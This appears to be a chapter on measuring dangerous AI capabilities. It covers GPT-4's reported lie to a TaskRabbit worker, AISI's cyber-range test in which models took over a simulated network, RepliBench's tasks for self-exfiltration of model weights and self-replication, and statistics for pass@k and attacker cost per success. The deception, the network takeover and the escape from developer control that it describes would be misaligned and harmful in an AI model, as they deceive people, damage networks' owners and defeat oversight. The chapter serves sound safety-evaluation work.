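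Researchers helped GPT-4 with this task, which people often retold as the story of an AI that decided to hire a human and deceive them. According to ARC's fuller account, GPT-4 had no tool for using web pages, so a researcher acted as its browser, carrying out its commands and describing the results. The evaluators had also suggested using TaskRabbit. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Did GPT-4 Hire And Then Lie To a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* and concluded that the model had received much more guidance than OpenAI's summary or the press coverage implied. Retellings also tended to leave out ARC's main finding, reported in the same system card, that in preliminary tests GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and surviving without human help.

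The experiment is weak evidence that GPT-4 could recruit people by itself. A model without that ability might well have got just as far, because the researchers supplied the idea and the means of carrying it out. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told GPT-4 to lie or supplied the excuse it used. The log is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie when a direct question threatened its task. ARC could have tested whether GPT-4 could recruit people by itself by repeating the experiment and removing one kind of help at a time.

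Human help matters less if the claim is about misuse, because a criminal would also operate a browser for a model or suggest a website. An experiment with a helpful human can fairly test what a person and a model can do together, as long as the evaluators describe it that way and record what the person did.

### What Zero Energy established

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed, which makes their success much harder to explain away. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

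The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the range's design had been through threat modelling and a security review. Constantin reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and that AISI spent four days in mid-November testing GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released.

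*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task, in which each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for it. The model had to gain administrative control of the research section and prove it by recovering a stored, scrambled version of an administrator's password. AISI gave it this objective and no other guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours.

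Most rival explanations fail here. The models could not have guessed such a string 12 times in a row. The range was new, so its solution could not have been in the training data, and the models had no internet access or human help. But the range did contain an unintended fault.

A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines at its edge. AISI said the models had in effect started from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore not evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

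The claim that the two Astra models could take over the network from a foothold still holds. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the fault did not let just any model take over the network. The Astra models still had to get past the internal defences, which they did by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

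Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, and finding them is part of an attacker's skill. The models did find and use a route that nobody had meant to leave open. But the test doesn't show how many real companies have a mistake this useful. AISI plans to separate the two questions in the next version by using one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result cannot show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security professionals, whose use it monitors. The Zero Energy result is closer to what those professionals could get the model to do. It would also apply to anyone who stole the model's weights or found a reliable way around the safeguards.

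No defenders responded to the attack, either. The range did run automated protection on its machines, so AISI can conclude that the models could succeed despite those controls, but not that they would have escaped notice or kept their access once someone noticed them. In the median run, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to spot GPT-6.2 Astra at work. AISI's data do not show whether a real team would have done so.

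Zorz lists several smaller conditions that also made the network easier to attack than the best-defended real ones. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. A small network has fewer weak points but is easier to search.

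These details help explain why two evaluators appear to disagree. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, whose definition also refers to hardened targets. Both may be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy was far better protected than "The Last Ones", but some of its protections were off. Anyone applying the result to a particular company should compare that company's defences with those in the test.

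The comparison between the models holds up best, since GPT-5.6 Sol was released only in July and the newer models beat a range it could not. But AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. For the same reason, AISI called the successful models' results "a floor, not a ceiling". Those models might get further with a better scaffold or a human guide.

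### Succeeding at the parts

Zero Energy tested an attack from its starting point to its goal. Evaluators cannot always do this safely. If a model might be able to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there against its developer's wishes, a complete and realistic test could cause the accident it was designed to prevent. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland, Pencharz and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at AISI, therefore breaks this danger into parts, with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of a secure system, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there for a long time.

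The best of the five models that Black and colleagues tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 15 of the 20 task families, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries was above 50%. When only the hardest version of each task was counted, that fell to nine families. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating itself, so a model that passes 15 of 20 tests of self-replication is not necessarily three-quarters of the way to doing it.

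A model has to complete every necessary stage to replicate itself, so excellent results at some stages would not make up for failure at another. The models could rent computers from cloud providers and write programs that spread copies of themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up a copy that would keep running reliably.

The scoring also makes a model look closer to completing all four stages in sequence than it is. A model needs a success rate of only 6.7% on a task to have an even chance of at least one success in ten tries. If it had that success rate at each of the four stages, and only one try at each, it would complete all four about once in 50,000 attempts. In practice it could retry some stages, for example by applying for a second cloud account after a refusal. But a failed attempt to copy the weights might alert the developer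 and rule out a second attempt.

Another weakness of testing parts separately is that each test starts fresh, while in a complete attempt the model has to work with whatever it produced earlier. For example, an account it opened under a carelessly chosen false name might pass the first test but fail a check a week later.

Adding up the parts can also understate a danger. A person could do the one thing the model cannot, such as passing an identity check, and Black and colleagues expected that human help could close the remaining gaps. A model might also skip a stage. If it could take over other people's computers, for example, it might not need money to rent any. The 2025 verdict was reasonable for the models of that time, but it is not a reason to feel reassured about the much stronger models of late 2026.

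### What the model adds

A model that completes a whole dangerous task may still add little to the danger, if the people who want to do harm can already do the task without it. Marginal risk is the difference that the model makes:

marginal risk = P(harm | actor with the model) − P(harm | same actor without it)

Here "without it" means with everything else the actor already has, including search engines, existing software, hired experts and other AI models.

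CSIS explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible, and the ladder's rungs are an actor's money, expertise, materials, staff and access. A state starts with most of the rungs and a novice with very few. A model adds the same rungs for everyone, but they may be enough to reach the gate only for an actor who was already near it. Marginal risk therefore always depends on the actor and the harm, so no single figure for a model covers every case.

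The usual way to measure how much a model helps is a controlled trial, in which some people use the model and others do the same task without it. CSIS describes one study in which people without expertise had to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet. The practical effect depends on the success rate with the internet alone. If that rate were 2%, the model would raise it to about 9%, and if it were 20%, to about 54%.

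Someone with a feasible plan still has to do the laboratory work to produce a virus. In a separate trial, 153 participants did laboratory work themselves, and AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed a series of stages. This is compatible with the first result, because the models helped people with writing, while the practical work depended on physical skill and on the procedures working. The models may also have had a real effect that the trial was too small to detect.

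Physical work is less of an obstacle in cybersecurity, and evidence has begun to arrive from real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses involved were new and the tools gave attackers "no new capability". But attacks had become faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous. An evaluator who asked only whether AI let attackers do something previously impossible would have put the marginal risk at zero, while organisations in several sectors were reporting break-ins.

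The marginal risk is still unknown for Zero Energy. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The five months AISI spent building and securing the range don't show how long skilled people would take to break into it. A state intelligence service can probably take over such networks already, so the model would mainly let it carry out more attacks at lower cost. A novice would gain much more from the model's skill, but would first need a foothold in the network and a version of the model without working safeguards.

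The choice of baseline can also make a danger seem smaller than it is. If a developer compares each new model with the best one already on the market, ten successive releases could each add only a little but together make a nearly impossible attack easy. Comparing every model with a world without AI would avoid this problem, but it would attribute to the newest model what attackers can already do with older ones. Comparison with existing models is more useful for deciding whether to release one more, provided that the same people already have access to the others, while comparison with no AI is better for deciding how strong a country's defences need to be.

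## Counting attempts: pass@k, pass^k and uncertainty

AISI recorded three successes in ten on "The Last Ones". An attacker who can afford five attempts would read that result very differently from a company that needs a tool to work five times in a row. The attacker cares about the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, which evaluators call pass@k. The company cares about the chance that all *k* runs succeed, which evaluators write as pass^k and pronounce "pass hat k". If the true rate is *p* and no run affects another, then:

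pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a model succeeds on each run with probability *p*, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed, pᵏ. When *p* is 30%, pass@5 is 83% and pass^5 is 0.2%. For a single run, both measures equal *p*.

### From writing programs to serving customers

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k standard. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python programs, and took the measure from a 2019 paper by Sumith Kulal and colleagues. Codex attempted 164 programming problems, and automatic tests checked every program it wrote. It solved 28.8% of the problems when it wrote one program for each, and 70.2% when it wrote 100 for each and only one had to pass. Pass@k suits programming because another attempt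 takes little effort and the tests show which program works.

Customer-service agents cannot retry a request many times until they succeed, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. The benchmark tests agents on requests to a simulated shop and airline. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

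### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

An evaluator does not know *p*, only that *c* of *n* runs succeeded. Putting *c*/*n* into the formulas in place of *p* gives estimates that are wrong on average, too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. Chen and colleagues instead consider every possible way of picking *k* of the *n* runs, and work out what share of those groups contains a success. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* things from *n*:

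estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Yao and colleagues do the same for groups that contain nothing but successes:

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both formulas require *k* to be no larger than *n*. If three of ten runs succeed, the estimated pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. There are 45 ways to pick two runs, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%.

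These estimators are unbiased, meaning their errors average out over many repetitions of the ten-run test. A single estimate can still be far off, especially when *k* is close to *n*. With three successes in ten runs, the estimated pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the runs must include a success. Yet a model with a true success rate of 30% would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends at least two to four times as many runs as *k*.

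OpenAI counts a cyber scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, which amounts to estimating pass@16 from 16 runs. The estimate for each scenario can only be 0% or 100%, and a model with a true success rate of 4.2% per trial would pass half the time.

The formulas also assume that the runs are independent attempts under the same conditions. If one run leaves behind a changed password or a half-finished program, the next run is a different task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, therefore reset the whole environment before each attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the cruder mistake of counting the test cases that one program passes as separate attempts. Sampling temperature also affects the scores. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because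 a higher temperature produces more varied attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one. The pass@1 and pass@100 scores in a paper may therefore come from the same model at different settings.

### What a count shows about the true rate

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. The intervals below use the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the lower end is the true rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. Over many tests, at least 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

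| Successes | Example | 95% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | A single demonstration | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones" | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", April | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | The later Mythos Preview checkpoint | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |

A single demonstration rules out only true success rates below 2.5%. Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 1 in 400 to nearly one half.

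Uncertainty about *p* carries over to the other measures. If Mythos Preview's true rate in April was between 7% and 65%, its pass@5 was between 29% and 99.5%, so the estimate of 92% is very imprecise. The improvement from three successes to six could also be due to chance, since two models that both had a true rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in ten runs each about a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint was probably better, but the evidence for that comes partly from its results on "Cooling Tower".

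The common shortcut of calculating the margin of error from the observed success rate can mislead when every run succeeds. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives a margin of zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) warns that a zero margin does not show that the true rate is 100%. A model that fails one run in five would still succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

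### Stopping at the first success

These intervals assume that the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. Suppose instead that an evaluator runs the model until it succeeds, then reports one success in *n* runs. If the true rate is 10%, the model succeeds on the first run 10% of the time, and the evaluator reports 100%. Another 9% of the time, it first succeeds on the second run, and the evaluator reports 50%. The average reported rate is p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p), where p is the true rate. Here that is about 26%, more than two and a half times the true rate.

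The simplest remedy is to finish the planned runs regardless of the results. An evaluator who can't do that can decide beforehand to stop at the second success and estimate the success rate as 1/(n − 1), which is right on average.

Evaluators also sometimes give extra runs to tasks that a model has not yet solved. This can be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it changes what the counts mean. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that a statistical model that assumes a fixed number of runs no longer describes such a test. The analysis has to account for how the evaluators decided when to run more.

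Reporting is most misleading when it omits the failures altogether. If a developer tries a demonstration 20 times and publishes only a recording of the one success, 1 success in 20 attempts looks like 1 in 1. A reader with the full record could conclude that the true success rate was probably below 25%, but a reader with only the recording couldn't rule out that the model never fails.

### Reporting the best of many

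An evaluator who reports every run for one model or prompt can still mislead readers if they chose it because it did well. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts, with ten runs each, and the true success rate is 10% for all of them. There is a 52% chance that at least one prompt will produce three or more successes. If the evaluator reports only that prompt, the result looks just like Mythos Preview's in April. The same thing happens when people report only the models that succeed. If 20 models each have a 5% chance at a task and each tries it once, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed.

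Trying many prompts is a legitimate part of elicitation, but after choosing the best one, the evaluator should measure its success rate on new runs. When Chen and colleagues compared Codex with two rival models, they tested the rivals at two or three temperatures and reported the best result for each. This favoured the rivals slightly, but the paper disclosed it, so readers could allow for it.

### What averages hide

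Most evaluations include many tasks, and the average success rate does not show how the successes are spread among them. Suppose two models both average a 10% success rate on ten tasks. One has a 10% chance on every task, so its pass@10 is 65%. The other always completes one task and never completes the other nine, so its pass@10 is 10%, and more attempts would not raise it. An evaluator who put the 10% average into the formula would get 65% for both. Evaluators therefore have to estimate pass@10 for each task and then average the estimates.

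A Google DeepMind study shows how large this effect can be. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, on 50 new hacking challenges. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs, or 16%, and solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once. If its chance of success had been 16% on every challenge, it would have solved nearly all of them in about 25 runs each.

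Instead, all the successes came from those 12 challenges. If the runs were spread evenly across challenges, the model succeeded about 69% of the time on them. It solved both of the trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. A reader who saw only the 16%, or only the 24% of challenges it ever solved, would not know that the model was fairly dependable on easy tasks and solved no hard ones. How much its failures on the hard ones prove is a separate question. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out an attack from start to finish.

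Newer models show the same unevenness. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%, meaning it completed nearly half the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have done that on almost none of them. Its failures were instead concentrated in the remaining tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Chinese model, had an average success rate of 51.7%. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 11% every time.

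### How much results vary between repeats

Bjarnason and colleagues found across 60,000 runs that agents are not predictable even at temperature 0. One agent solved 34.4% of software repair tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries (pass@5), and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). They calculated that detecting a true improvement of two percentage points would typically take about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and that detecting one point would take 36. Many published improvements are this small and rest on a single run.

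Scores were much steadier in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools. It repeated its full evaluation three times for two models. The standard deviation between repeats was 1.2 points for one model and 0.7 for the other, and their ranking never changed. In contrast, *Business Arena* (2026), in which agents run a business in a simulated marketplace, reports that 35.2% of the variation in final wealth came from differences between repeated runs of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average but lost money in one of its ten runs.

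These results are compatible, because good and bad luck on separate tasks tends to cancel out in an average. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on the same 32 test cases, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet the agent passed only 15 cases every time and failed one every time, and its results on the other 16 varied. A cyber range is one long task, so luck can't cancel out across tasks, and evaluators should expect results to vary at least as much as they did on those 16 cases.

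More runs also cannot make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that when an evaluator uses *M* tasks, with *N* runs of each, to estimate the average success rate on tasks of that kind, the variance of the estimate is:

(variance of true rates between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × N)

Extra runs shrink only the part that contains *N*. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. The formula also assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks at random from those of interest, which builders of cyber ranges do not do.

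### Predicting more attempts than anyone has made

Attackers may make thousands of attempts where an evaluator made ten, so an evaluator may want to estimate pass@k for larger *k*. For a single task this requires only *p*, but a small uncertainty about *p* becomes a large uncertainty about pass@k. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is compatible with a pass@100 anywhere from 22% to almost 100%.

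Singh and Singh prove that *n* runs per task determine the average pass@*k* across tasks only up to *k* = *n*, except in special cases, even if the number of tasks is unlimited. For example, suppose there are two tasks, one that a model can never do and one that it does once in a thousand runs. In 16 runs, the model will almost always fail at both, but in 1,000 runs it has a 63% chance of completing the second.

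Singh and Singh tested how much this matters with public data that include 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They examined how precisely 16 attempts per problem could determine the share of problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts, with ordinary sampling noise removed. The highest share compatible with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts per problem, the estimate became almost exact in one case but stayed uncertain in others.

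Researchers can still fit a curve and extend it, and the forecast may be good, but it then depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the runs. On one set of school mathematics problems, a popular choice of curve understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85, under one way of treating problems with no recorded successes.

### Whether large k marks the limit of a model's ability

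Some researchers use pass@k at large *k* to find the limit of what a model can do at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which here rewarded a model whenever an automatic check found its answer correct. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128.

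Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solvable by a model if the model solved it in at least one attempt. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but did not teach them new ways to reason. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) still uses large *k* to locate a model's "reasoning capacity boundary".

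The main objection to pass@k is that it rewards luck. For any true success rate above zero, it approaches 100% as *k* grows. Brooker's *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* gives the example of rolling a chosen number on a 20-sided die, which succeeds only 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in an unrelated paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, found a similar case with a real model. A base model solved every problem in a set of probability problems within 8,192 tries, but the answers took only 30 different values.

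Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate is at least τ. On probability problems unlike those used in training, the base model looked strong when τ was below 1%, but its score fell sharply when τ rose to 2.5%. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. As *k* grows, almost all the weight moves to values near zero. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k* between 2 and 32 for similar reasons.

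Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its tries, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They also tested programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. So the objection is strong for a task with 30 possible answers but weak for a 32-step attack on a network.

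The overtaking that Yue and colleagues reported may not even be real. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine publicly available trained models. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, in which the trained model leads its base model over few attempts but trails it over many. The support was narrow, and it disappeared when Yang corrected for having tested nine models. The limit on answer length could also change the result. For one model on the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossover with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, a crossover without statistical support at 16,000, and a supported one at 32,000. The base model wrote longer answers, so a tight limit cut off more of them.

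Some crossovers survived on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit. Two small models fell behind their base model between about 10 and 60 tries, while two larger ones showed no supported loss. Yang traced the deficit at high numbers of tries to the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. The base model had solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. On average, training helped with hard problems, so the crossover is poor evidence that training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

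Training can also make an almost hopeless task feasible without teaching any new step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models on single steps in invented systems of algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem about 0.24% of the time, and will usually fail 128 times in a row. If training raises its accuracy to 70% per step, it solves the problem 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but Yue and colleagues might call it more efficient use of an old one.

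Further attempts also can't make up for a limit within each run. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) varies both the number of tries and the number of searches an agent may make in each try. Finding the nationality of a film's director, for example, may take one search to identify the director and another to look that person up, so repeating a run that allows only one search does not help much. On 100 questions of this kind, with 64 tries and up to five searches in each, a trained agent solved 81 and its base model 77. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that training expanded the agent's abilities. But the trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

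Pass@k at large *k* is useful for identifying tasks with a true success rate above roughly 1/*k* in a particular set-up. Those tasks don't mark the limit of a model's ability, because a longer answer, another search or more training can change which tasks qualify. Milletarì and Kundu likewise note that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what a model could do after more training. The objection that a success was lucky matters less when the question is whether a model is dangerous, since a success that needed 1,000 tries is still a success. Brooker accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, a reliable check exists and no human is waiting for the result. Some automated attacks meet those conditions.

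## When a rare success is dangerous and when reliability is needed

An attacker who can retry a task cheaply may not mind that a model usually fails at it. If a model solves a hacking challenge in 1% of its runs and each run costs $1, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 before one works. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* uses this example to argue that a low success rate can hide a serious danger, since many criminals can afford $100. The full argument has four premises:

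1. Attempts are cheap.
2. A failed attempt costs the attacker nothing beyond the price of the run.
3. The attacker can tell which attempt succeeded.
4. A single success does the harm.

When all four are true, a low success rate does little except raise the attacker's costs, so an evaluator should estimate those costs.

### What a success costs

Irregular proposes a measure called expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. It gives results for a leading model on two of its challenges. One involved a misused encryption scheme. The other required the model to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known vulnerability.

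| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused encryption | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network and known vulnerability | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular thinks evaluators should treat challenges like these as practically solved.

Successful runs cost less than average because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit. On the network challenge the limit was 1,000 steps, so most of the $965 went to long failed runs. An attacker could probably spend less by stopping runs early. For example, if every successful run had cost less than $15, an attacker who stopped each run at $15 would pay at most about $360 per success.

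The expected cost is only an average, and an unlucky attacker will pay more. Someone who spends $224 on the encryption challenge gets about 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the number of independent attempts needed for any chosen chance of success, *s*:

n = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For a 95% chance of at least one success, a model with a 10% success rate needs 29 attempts, and one with a 2% success rate needs 149. By the same formula, an attacker would need 175 runs of the encryption challenge (about $670) and 71 runs of the network challenge (about $2,850), and many criminal groups could afford either amount.

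The success rates are less certain than the dollar figures make them seem. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was Irregular's count, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

The same calculation applies to productive work, where a firm wants to know what a correct answer costs. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide the expected cost of one attempt by its probability of success, assuming that attempts are independent, and treat the cost as infinite if the model can never succeed. They then compare models with a qualified human, whom they assume almost always succeeds, and take the cheapest option for each problem. The comparison with a human also helps in judging danger. A model that completes an attack for $965 adds little for someone who could hire a person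 to do it for $500, but a great deal for someone who would otherwise have to pay $50,000.

A less able model can also be cheaper. In the example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, the model with a 2% success rate needs about five times as many attempts as the one with a 10% rate. If each of its attempts costs a tenth as much, it costs about half as much in total.

Irregular lists several limits of its measure. An organised group with its own tools may pay less than the evaluator did, while a novice who can't rebuild the evaluator's set-up may pay more. Active defences on real systems can also raise the cost. Prices fall over time, and a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars. If a model never succeeds, the evaluator should report how much the attempts cost, because failure after spending $10,000 is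 much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after spending $2.

### When failures have consequences

Criminals who attack thousands of organisations at once come closest to meeting all four premises. A failed cyberattack often leaves the target unchanged and the way in still open. Proving who was responsible is hard, and defenders have to pick out real attacks from a lot of harmless traffic. Attackers can tell that a run has succeeded when they have a stolen file or a working login, and one break-in may be enough to make money.

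Retrying does not always help even these criminals, because a model's success rate on individual targets can differ widely from its average. If a model always breaks into one network in a hundred and never into the others, someone who attacks 1,000 networks once each can still expect about ten break-ins, but gains nothing by attacking the same network again.

A spy trying to enter one closely guarded system is in a different position. As Irregular points out, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, close that route for good or cause a political scandal. Suppose that each failure has a probability *q* of ending the campaign, and that the attacker otherwise keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. The probability of eventual success is then:

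p / (p + q(1 − p))

| Success rate per attempt | 1% of failures end the campaign | 10% do | 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If no failure ended the campaign, all of these models would eventually succeed. But if one failure in ten ends it, the model with a 1% success rate will probably never get in, however much money the attacker has. Evaluators assessing this kind of attack should therefore record how often failed runs set off alarms, as well as how often runs succeed.

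Cost per success does not show this difference. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. That is close to the $224 for the encryption challenge, where the success rate was 1.7%. The tasks are very different, but the owner of a well-guarded network could not tell from the cost alone which result to worry about.

Reliability matters even more for physical attacks. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might get a plan from a model for a few cents, but each attempt to carry it out could use up materials and weeks of work, injure the people involved or attract attention. If each attempt takes two weeks and has a 1% chance of working, a laboratory that makes one attempt after another for a year has only a 23% chance of succeeding at least once. A model could write 1,000 plans overnight, but someone would still have to choose which to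 try, and a novice may not know enough to choose well.

In these cases, the success rate of the model's answers is a poor guide to the danger. Evaluators need to know how often a person who follows the advice would succeed, and how many attempts that person could survive, afford and conceal.

### Outputs that need producing only once

Some successes are valuable because people can reuse them. An exploit, a program that breaks into software through a flaw, costs almost nothing to copy. If an attacker spends $10,000 on failed runs before a model writes a working exploit, and the exploit works on 10,000 machines, the cost is $1 per machine. The attacker does not need the model for the later break-ins, so the model's low success rate no longer matters.

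The exploit's reliability still matters. A program that crashes its target half the time may be good enough for an untargeted attack but useless against an alert defender. It also becomes less useful as owners of vulnerable machines install a fix.

A mathematical proof doesn't expire in this way. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture about the unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, at a rate of n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

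For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. This is small, but it disproves the conjecture because it does not shrink as *n* grows. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

After OpenAI verified the proof, it measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. The proof would be just as correct if the model found it only once in a thousand tries, but the success rate helps predict whether the model could solve similar problems and how much compute that would take. A chart of success rate against test-time compute is more useful for this prediction than a single success or a single percentage.

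However, the chart covers only the unit-distance problem. OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the result for this one because the model solved it. The model's success rate on this problem is therefore probably higher than its average across the collection.

A rare success can also provide dangerous knowledge that people can use repeatedly. If a model once gave a group a reliable method for making a weapon, the group could follow it again without having to search for instructions, though they would have to repeat the physical work each time.

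### Working for weeks without supervision

A single success counts for much less when the danger depends on a model operating by itself for weeks. Such a model might have escaped its developer's control and need to keep itself running, or it might be carrying out a whole research programme. In either case, it would have to keep making good decisions after its early successes, and one bad decision could undo them. Starting again could take weeks, if it was possible at all.

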